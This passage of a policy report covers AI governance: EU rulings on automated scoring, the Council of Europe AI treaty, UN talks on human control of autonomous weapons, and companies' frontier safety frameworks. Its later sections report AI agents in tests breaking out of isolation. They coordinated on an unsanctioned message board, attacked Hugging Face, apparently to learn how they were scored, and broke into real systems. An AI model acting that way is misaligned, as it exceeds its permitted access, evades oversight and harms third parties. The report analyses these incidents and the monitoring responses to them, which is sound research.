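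In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this exemption in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her, a prediction of how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her a general description, kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

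The Court ruled on 7 December that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German judges who had referred the case found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask for an explanation from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

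This test concerns what people do with a score, not whether someone has the authority to reject it, so it is closer to an outcome requirement than anything in Article 14. But "draws strongly" is also vague, because the Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the phrase applies.

Austria's highest administrative court applied the ruling within weeks. The country's employment service had developed an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and this sorting affected the support they could get. A lower court had accepted the algorithm because counsellors made the final decision. The higher court set that judgment aside, holding that the test was whether the algorithm's result largely determined what the counsellors decided.

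In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to an authority or a court, which decides how much to disclose.

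These rulings make it harder to use a passive reviewer as legal protection, but they would not cover every harmful system. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against the generic AI so often that a court might well find they had not drawn strongly on it. Their decisions would then fall outside the rule on automated decisions, even though the AI had biased the professionals against women. The rejected women could still sue for discrimination, but they would first have to discover it.

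## What happens when governments keep the meaning to themselves?

In two sets of negotiations, each government kept most of the power to decide what the key vague terms require of it, rather than handing that power to a standards body. One took place at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, which adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The other is at the UN in Geneva, where governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets since 2014.

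### A treaty that lets each state decide about companies

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its principles include dignity, equality, privacy, reliability and "adequate" transparency and oversight. How far they apply depends on who uses the AI and for what.

| Use of AI | What the treaty requires once it is in force |
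|---|---|
| By public authorities, or companies acting for them | The state must apply all the principles |
| By other companies | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| For national security | The state need not apply the treaty, but must respect international law |
| For national defence | Nothing |

The treaty would therefore fully cover a welfare office that uses AI to decide claims. For private uses, such as an employer's recruitment tool, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report published with the treaty counts voluntary measures among these, and a state may change its declaration at any time. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

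The news site Euractiv reported in January 2024 that the United States, backed by Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, wanted to exempt companies from the treaty unless a state opted to include them. The European Commission resisted. Campaigners objected too, but the committee had moved the drafting into sessions that excluded them a year earlier, so they did so largely from outside the negotiations. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted the compromise. The EU's data protection supervisor warned that such general provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently.

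The compromise was meant to make it possible for the United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, to join the treaty. The country had no general federal law on AI companies, and its Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority. The United States signed in September 2024 but had not ratified the treaty by mid-2026.

By then only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the treaty had 21 signatories, including all the G7 members (France, Germany and Italy count through the EU). The Council of Europe says the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, so it did not yet bind anyone, including the EU. The EU is not a member and joined in place of its own governments, so those three ratifications will have to come from countries such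 as Norway, Switzerland and Britain.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the EU added a declaration about private companies when it ratified the treaty. The European Commission has long said that the EU will carry out the treaty through the AI Act. The European standards committee JTC 21 will therefore determine much of what the treaty means for a recruitment tool sold in Paris.

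### What HUDERIA adds

In November 2024 the committee that negotiated the treaty adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method has four parts, which a welfare office might use as follows:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, the office looks at what the system is for, how its developers built it and where it will operate, and decides whether AI is suitable at all.
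2. In the stakeholder engagement, it finds out who could be affected and consults them.
3. In the risk and impact assessment, it rates each possible harm by its seriousness, the number of people it would affect, its probability and how far anyone could reverse it.
4. In the mitigation plan, it decides how to avoid or reduce the harms and compensate people for those that remain.

The reversibility rating is a useful addition because the office can recover money it paid by mistake, but a family that lost its home after a wrong refusal may never get it back.

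But HUDERIA sets no level of harm at which the office must stop, so the office or its government has to choose one. HUDERIA is also voluntary. The treaty requires states to have some system for managing risks, but they may adopt HUDERIA, adapt it or use something else.

Once the treaty is in force, its members will meet as a Conference of the Parties and report to it on what they have done. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it cannot overrule a government. The treaty leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. The European Court of Human Rights can still rule against most of the European members, but only under the European Convention on Human Rights.

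### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to argue that people must keep "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. It deliberately left the phrase's meaning open, and later wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that governments still had to define the control they wanted.

In 2016, the campaign group Article 36 proposed what "meaningful human control" over weapons should require. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The person using it should have accurate information about the objective, the weapon and the surroundings, be able to judge and intervene in time, and work within a system that holds somebody accountable. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a screen prompts him to would not meet this standard.

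Delegates soon began using the phrase at the UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

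A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards, so the two phrases would probably permit different things.

| Weapon | "Meaningful human control", as Article 36 explains it | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it | Allowed, with limits on targets, area and time | Allowed, without the senior review that most autonomous weapons need |
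| A drone that strikes when an operator approves its suggestion, with seconds to decide and no other information | Not allowed | Probably allowed, and the directive would treat it as only semi-autonomous |
| A drone that searches a large area for hours and destroys any tank it finds | Probably not allowed, because the commander cannot know where or when it will strike | Possibly allowed, after tests and senior review |
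| A drone that attacks people who match a sensor profile | Not allowed, because Article 36 wants a ban on such weapons | Possibly allowed, after tests and senior review |

The law of armed conflict applies to every row of the table. It requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions, so a weapon that passes the American test can still be illegal to use in a particular village.

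### How the UN wording changed

In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the UN expert group, began circulating a draft that delegates revised over two and a half years. The July 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36 (2024) treated this phrase as equivalent to its own. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) likewise treats the content of the rule as more important than the term used.

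The expert group's draft on lethal autonomous weapons became weaker. In November 2024, it prohibited using weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) instead contained a duty to exercise such judgement and control. Human Rights Watch complained that the new wording did not make clear that weapons without them were prohibited. The group had also removed a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

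The July 2026 draft restored some of this. It again required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed. It also prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

In the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the delegates argued over the chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" can no longer describe "control", so a limit built into the software, such as a boundary the drone cannot cross, could count as control.

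In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase could lead readers to expect continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Singapore objected to another proposal, that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout an operation, and gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

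The delegates also disagreed about whether the measures listed under the phrase were compulsory. The Red Cross insisted that all of them were required, and pointed out that they were already general and set no maximum area or duration for an attack. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could make the safeguards optional.

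The report that the group adopted on 4 September kept the new word order. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report by describing a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and did not mention predictability or reliability. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. In *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, Morales (2026) reports the result under a headline saying that the UN defined the weapons but diluted control over them.

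This is better evidence of deliberate vagueness than anything available for the summit declarations, because negotiators removed firmer wording and several explained why they preferred a looser phrase.

They were more careful with the definition of the weapons. In a United Nations transcript, the chair reads out the group's understanding of it. The definition covers any weapon that can perform the functions described, whatever its designers intended. If personnel have picked out a particular formation to attack, that is a "specific group of targets". If they only name a class, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack, the definition still covers the weapon.

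Nobody read out a similar shared understanding of "control and human judgment", but Türkiye put its own on record before the adoption. It said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that even the word "must" bound each state only as far as its existing obligations did. That reading allowed Türkiye to join the consensus while Austria continued to insist that humans must always remain in control. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242 in the same way in 1967, with each delegation speaking for itself.

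### The outcome of the Review Conference

CCW members met on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The talks ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

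The word "elaborate" is also useful to people who disagree, because supporters of a treaty can treat it as permission to start drafting one, while opponents can point out that it commits nobody to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

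### Military reviewers decide in the meantime

A military that wants an autonomous weapon now has to decide for itself how much human control is enough. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own rules. States do not have to publish their reviews or show them to one another.

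Lawyers usually cannot answer the question from a description of the weapon. For the tank-hunting drone, they would need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank in different weather and terrain, and how far it can travel before someone can recall it. They could then approve it for use only in a desert, or for only 20 minutes at a time. The UN text sets neither limit, so the reviewers' conditions may be the most specific requirements the weapon ever has to meet.

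Other officials influence the answer before the lawyers do. According to a summary of research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reproduced by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, when militaries buy a weapon they specify how people and machines will interact. If a procurement officer orders a drone with no radio link for recalling it, a later reviewer can reject it or restrict its use, but cannot easily add the link.

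The American procedure is unusually well documented. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or prompt its operator for instructions. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve the weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. Congress requires regular reports on approvals and waivers until the end of 2029.

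These checks have some value because a military does not want weapons that hit its own troops, but that interest protects civilians less reliably. All the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and outsiders can rarely find out whether they have ever rejected one.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the United States and China both published statements affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

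The statements are not a treaty and include no way to check compliance. They are clearer than most AI declarations because they concern a single decision, but they do not settle how much AI may influence it. If a warning system wrongly reported an attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but perhaps without time to check the warning. The United States went further in a 2022 policy document, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

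Neither leader had to give up a weapon to make the promise, and few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without their approval. Autonomous drones are harder to agree on because armies expect to gain an advantage from them.

### Is it better to be precise or to keep everyone in?

Supporters of precise rules worry that a vague new text could weaken existing law. Suppose the tank-hunting drone kills a family on a tractor. Under current law, an investigator can ask whether the commander took all feasible precautions. If a new treaty requires only judgement suited to the context, the commander's government may argue that a briefing before launch was enough, and that the newer, more specific rule should prevail. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine international law.

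Negotiators can reduce this risk by writing that existing law remains the minimum, and the 2026 report affirms that the law of armed conflict applies. Adding limits that an investigator can check would be more effective. The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict targets to "military objectives by nature". That category includes a tank but not a house that fighters are using, because the house becomes civilian again when they leave.

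The major military powers see less need for new rules. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, while others point out that existing law places duties on states and people, not machines. Russia also wants each state to choose its own form of control. It would probably reject a text that took this choice away, and under the consensus rule its objection would block adoption.

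Supporters of openness can add that countries without autonomous weapons gain little from binding only one another. But precise terms do not always keep major military powers from joining. In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. To reach agreement, members had to accept a definition based on what the laser's designers intended, the approach that the group on autonomous weapons rejected. The ban was also easier to accept because few armies depended on such lasers.

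Governments can also agree on a precise treaty without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but its prohibition is clear and its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they feared Russia. A precise treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly have real effects on its members until one of them felt threatened by a country outside it.

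The 2026 consensus seems valuable for its definition, which future negotiators can use. It is much less valuable as a rule on human control, because a government can accept it without changing any of its weapons.

### Compared with the standards committees

Europe's standards committee has produced more specific requirements than either set of diplomats. Its first finished standard mostly covers procedures, but a company can fail an audit of them. Its draft on bias requires a provider to set error limits before testing. The weapons text requires a state to exercise control and judgement but sets no maximum area, duration or rate of mistaken attacks. HUDERIA comes closest to the committee's work, but no state has to use it.

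Outsiders could see far more of the weapons talks than of the committee's meetings. UNODA's page for the 2026 sessions lists successive drafts and working papers, and links to recordings of the public meetings. Access was incomplete, since governments also negotiated informally, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement before the text was public. Still, anyone can find out which countries wanted to move the word "human", whereas the drafters of a European standard may not disclose who argued for what.

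Once the drafting ends, the advantage shifts to European standards, which are open to more outside scrutiny than weapons reviews. The public has a right to read a listed European standard, market authorities can demand a provider's documents, and the European Commission can refuse to list a standard it considers too weak. Nobody outside a defence ministry normally sees its weapons reviews, and no international body can send one back. A ministry could publish how many weapons its reviewers had rejected or restricted without revealing how they work, which would give outsiders some evidence that the reviews can stop a weapon.

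## What did AI companies make of their promise to keep advanced models safe?

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework for its most capable models, with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

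The quoted words do not specify who makes that judgment. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets them to mean that the company does. The commitments ask each company to consult "trusted actors", such as its home government, and to explain how it chose its thresholds, but no government has to approve the thresholds.

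According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds, for example for models that help people build biological or chemical weapons. The statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, contains none, so only the companies' own thresholds were available.

### Three companies' rules on cyberattack

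A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Three companies' frameworks differ sharply on cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking risk. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

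Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". In early 2025, a model reached the level for cyberattack if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under the new one, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers enough to add harm on a severe scale. An engineer could at least try to estimate a tenfold cost reduction, but somebody has to decide what counts as severe.

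The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which California law requires it to publish. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the framework has legal force that a voluntary policy lacks.

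| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyberattack | High and Critical | None in the main policy; tiers in the compliance framework | A critical capability level, with an earlier alert |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | For the risks in the main policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
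| What must follow | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing specific to cyberattack in the main policy | A written safety case, which the internal body must approve before a broad release |
| Who can change the rule | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the same group | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google |

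The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The source for Google's approval procedure is ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A separate analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

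OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but the final rating reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Outsiders can't easily tell who does the assessing. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

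*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that experts disagree about which measures companies should take once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their duties depend on what competitors do. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It may do so only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

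Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. If instead a careless rival is three months behind, Anthropic has no duty to wait, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The Seoul commitments make no exception for companies whose rivals are careless, but they let each company define "intolerable". A company could therefore decide that a risk is tolerable because somebody else would create it anyway, and so keep its promise without making its model any safer.

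### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The three companies issued 11 new versions of their frameworks between February 2025 and July 2026. Seven were Anthropic's. These changes mattered most:

| Date and company | Change | Tighter or looser | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but dropped the duty to design tests for the next safety level in advance | Both | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
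| April 2025, OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion, added the clause on careless rivals, and required safeguards against misaligned models used inside the company | Both | Persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security must stop | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by outsiders is more likely |
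| September 2025, Google | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more oversight of internal use | Tighter | The addition builds on its research into manipulation |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause, and added regular risk reports | Both | Pausing alone could let less careful companies set the pace |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Let fewer employees see complete risk reports, but required public notice of redactions | Both | Some details are too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

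Google's latest revision, in April 2026, also tightened its rules by adding lower "tracked" capability levels and a higher security standard. Anthropic may have had a sound reason to narrow its own security standard in May 2025, but it did so eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework drew more attention. The earlier framework rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The 2025 version covers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that swung a national election might not cause either kind of harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with OpenAI that persuasion needs a response from society, but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI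 from acting.

A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". OpenAI (2026) says it wrote the framework to match legal requirements in California and the EU's code for general-purpose models. The EU code lists manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, so OpenAI probably restored the category, which it had removed voluntarily, because of outside rules.

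Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put the required protections in place, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

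*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The company also began publishing risk reports on its models and a list of safety goals, though it can miss those goals without breaking the policy.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that such promises from any AI company are worthless.

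Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 the company's thresholds were closer to applying. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This suggests that the promise was easiest to keep while no model was close to triggering it. It does not show bad faith, since a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor basis for a pause.

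Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. One version required AI to double the rate of progress, which could mean how productive researchers are or how fast models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the second meaning. In July it added that the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady, reasoning that progress might then continue at the same pace. The clarification makes the threshold more precise and harder to reach.

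### Counting the frameworks and scoring the promises

Twenty companies had signed by the Paris summit in February 2025, the deadline for signatories to publish their thresholds. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR (2025) listed 12 published frameworks, one of them a draft from xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine of the 12. METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, which is a much easier test than whether the element would protect anyone.

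*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of the same 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the other frameworks would score only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause.

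A company can also write an excellent framework and ignore it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined promises made to the American government in 2023, not those made in Seoul. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, so the study shows how much outsiders could verify, not how well the companies behaved.

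The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or D-minus. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which sets out some of the evidence, notes that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google mentioned "ongoing analysis" in its framework but gave no details. These findings are more useful than the grades because the companies had promised in Seoul to explain how they chose their thresholds.

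After its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Without these techniques, a dangerous model can look harmless. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders would probably never have found out. But it also responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, so tests finished three days after the old deadline would no longer break the rule.

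### Did a threshold ever hold back a model?

For most models, reaching a threshold has led to more safeguards but no obvious delay in release. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that coming models might reach its High rating for biological risk, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating. It issued a similar warning about cyberattacks in December, as reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyberattack risk.

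OpenAI's Astra model was a harder test. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. The company slowed its release, although nobody had ordered it to. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

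On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. The announcement also concluded that the new safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Two days later, 27 days after its first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

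The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. It can argue that it was specifying the safeguards during those weeks and allowed only work that satisfied them. But "halt" could also reasonably mean stopping all development of the model, and the framework gives no outsider the authority to decide between these readings.

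OpenAI also judged whether the safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as automated monitoring, may catch some of the remaining 8.5%. The framework sets no minimum for the refusal rate or for how much the other defences catch, so OpenAI chose how much risk was acceptable after seeing the results.

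The process still placed some burden on OpenAI. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company describes pausing some training for two weeks and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

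This is good evidence that a company's own framework can restrict a product it wants to sell, but the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI began the two-week pause after its agents broke into another company's systems, and it cited both the break-in and the concerns about Astra as reasons for slowing down. It is hard to know how long OpenAI would have waited because of the threshold alone.

### A government tester and a company's definition

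Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute after the Bletchley summit in 2023. The institute tests advanced models, largely through voluntary agreements with their developers, and cannot block a release. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

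The test fits OpenAI's definition fairly well. The network was well protected, nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research. But the test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no defenders were responding and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Outside confirmation is valuable because a company might be tempted to rate its own model too low. But the institute checked OpenAI's measurement against OpenAI's own definition of Critical. If OpenAI had defined the term more narrowly, the same results might have supported a lower rating. The testers had also switched off the safeguards, so their results show how dangerous the models could be without them. The test did not cover the safeguards themselves, which OpenAI relied on in deciding to release Astra.

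### The break-ins during testing

The incident that contributed to OpenAI's pause happened in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

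OpenAI believes that the safeguards it uses for released products would have prevented the attack. This suggests that the framework required safeguards at the wrong stage. For a model rated High, it required protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". A company can easily treat a test as neither an outside release nor a large-scale deployment. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools.

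OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Yet it placed long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out such an attack without human direction, in a category for further research and set no threshold for it.

Anthropic had similar problems. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's main policy has no cyberattack threshold that these models could have crossed, and its sabotage threshold covers actions that make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

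A framework meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover testing, because a more capable model could cause a catastrophe by the same route as in these incidents, escaping from a test before anyone had decided whether to release it. A defender of the frameworks could reply that they exist to prevent catastrophes and that ordinary security rules should deal with break-ins. This is fair as far as the damage goes, since nothing suggests that these incidents came close to killing thousands of people.

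In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had promised an update before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had reached that level. In the meantime, it extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

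In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further measures. Models now train without an internet connection, and staff can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An inspector with access could check the 35-second limit by timing it, but could not measure compliance with a term like "sufficiently minimize". However, OpenAI chose the limit itself, and its voluntary framework gives no inspector a right to enter.

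In June 2026, before the break-ins, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would give outsiders more power. It would require developers to test their models, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them. The proposal covers four risks, including cyberattack, which Anthropic's own main policy leaves out.

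## What changes when a regulator supervises the drafting?

The EU already has an agency with some of these powers, the European Commission's AI Office. It supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Act has imposed duties on these developers since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Act covers these duties in only a few lines, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them.

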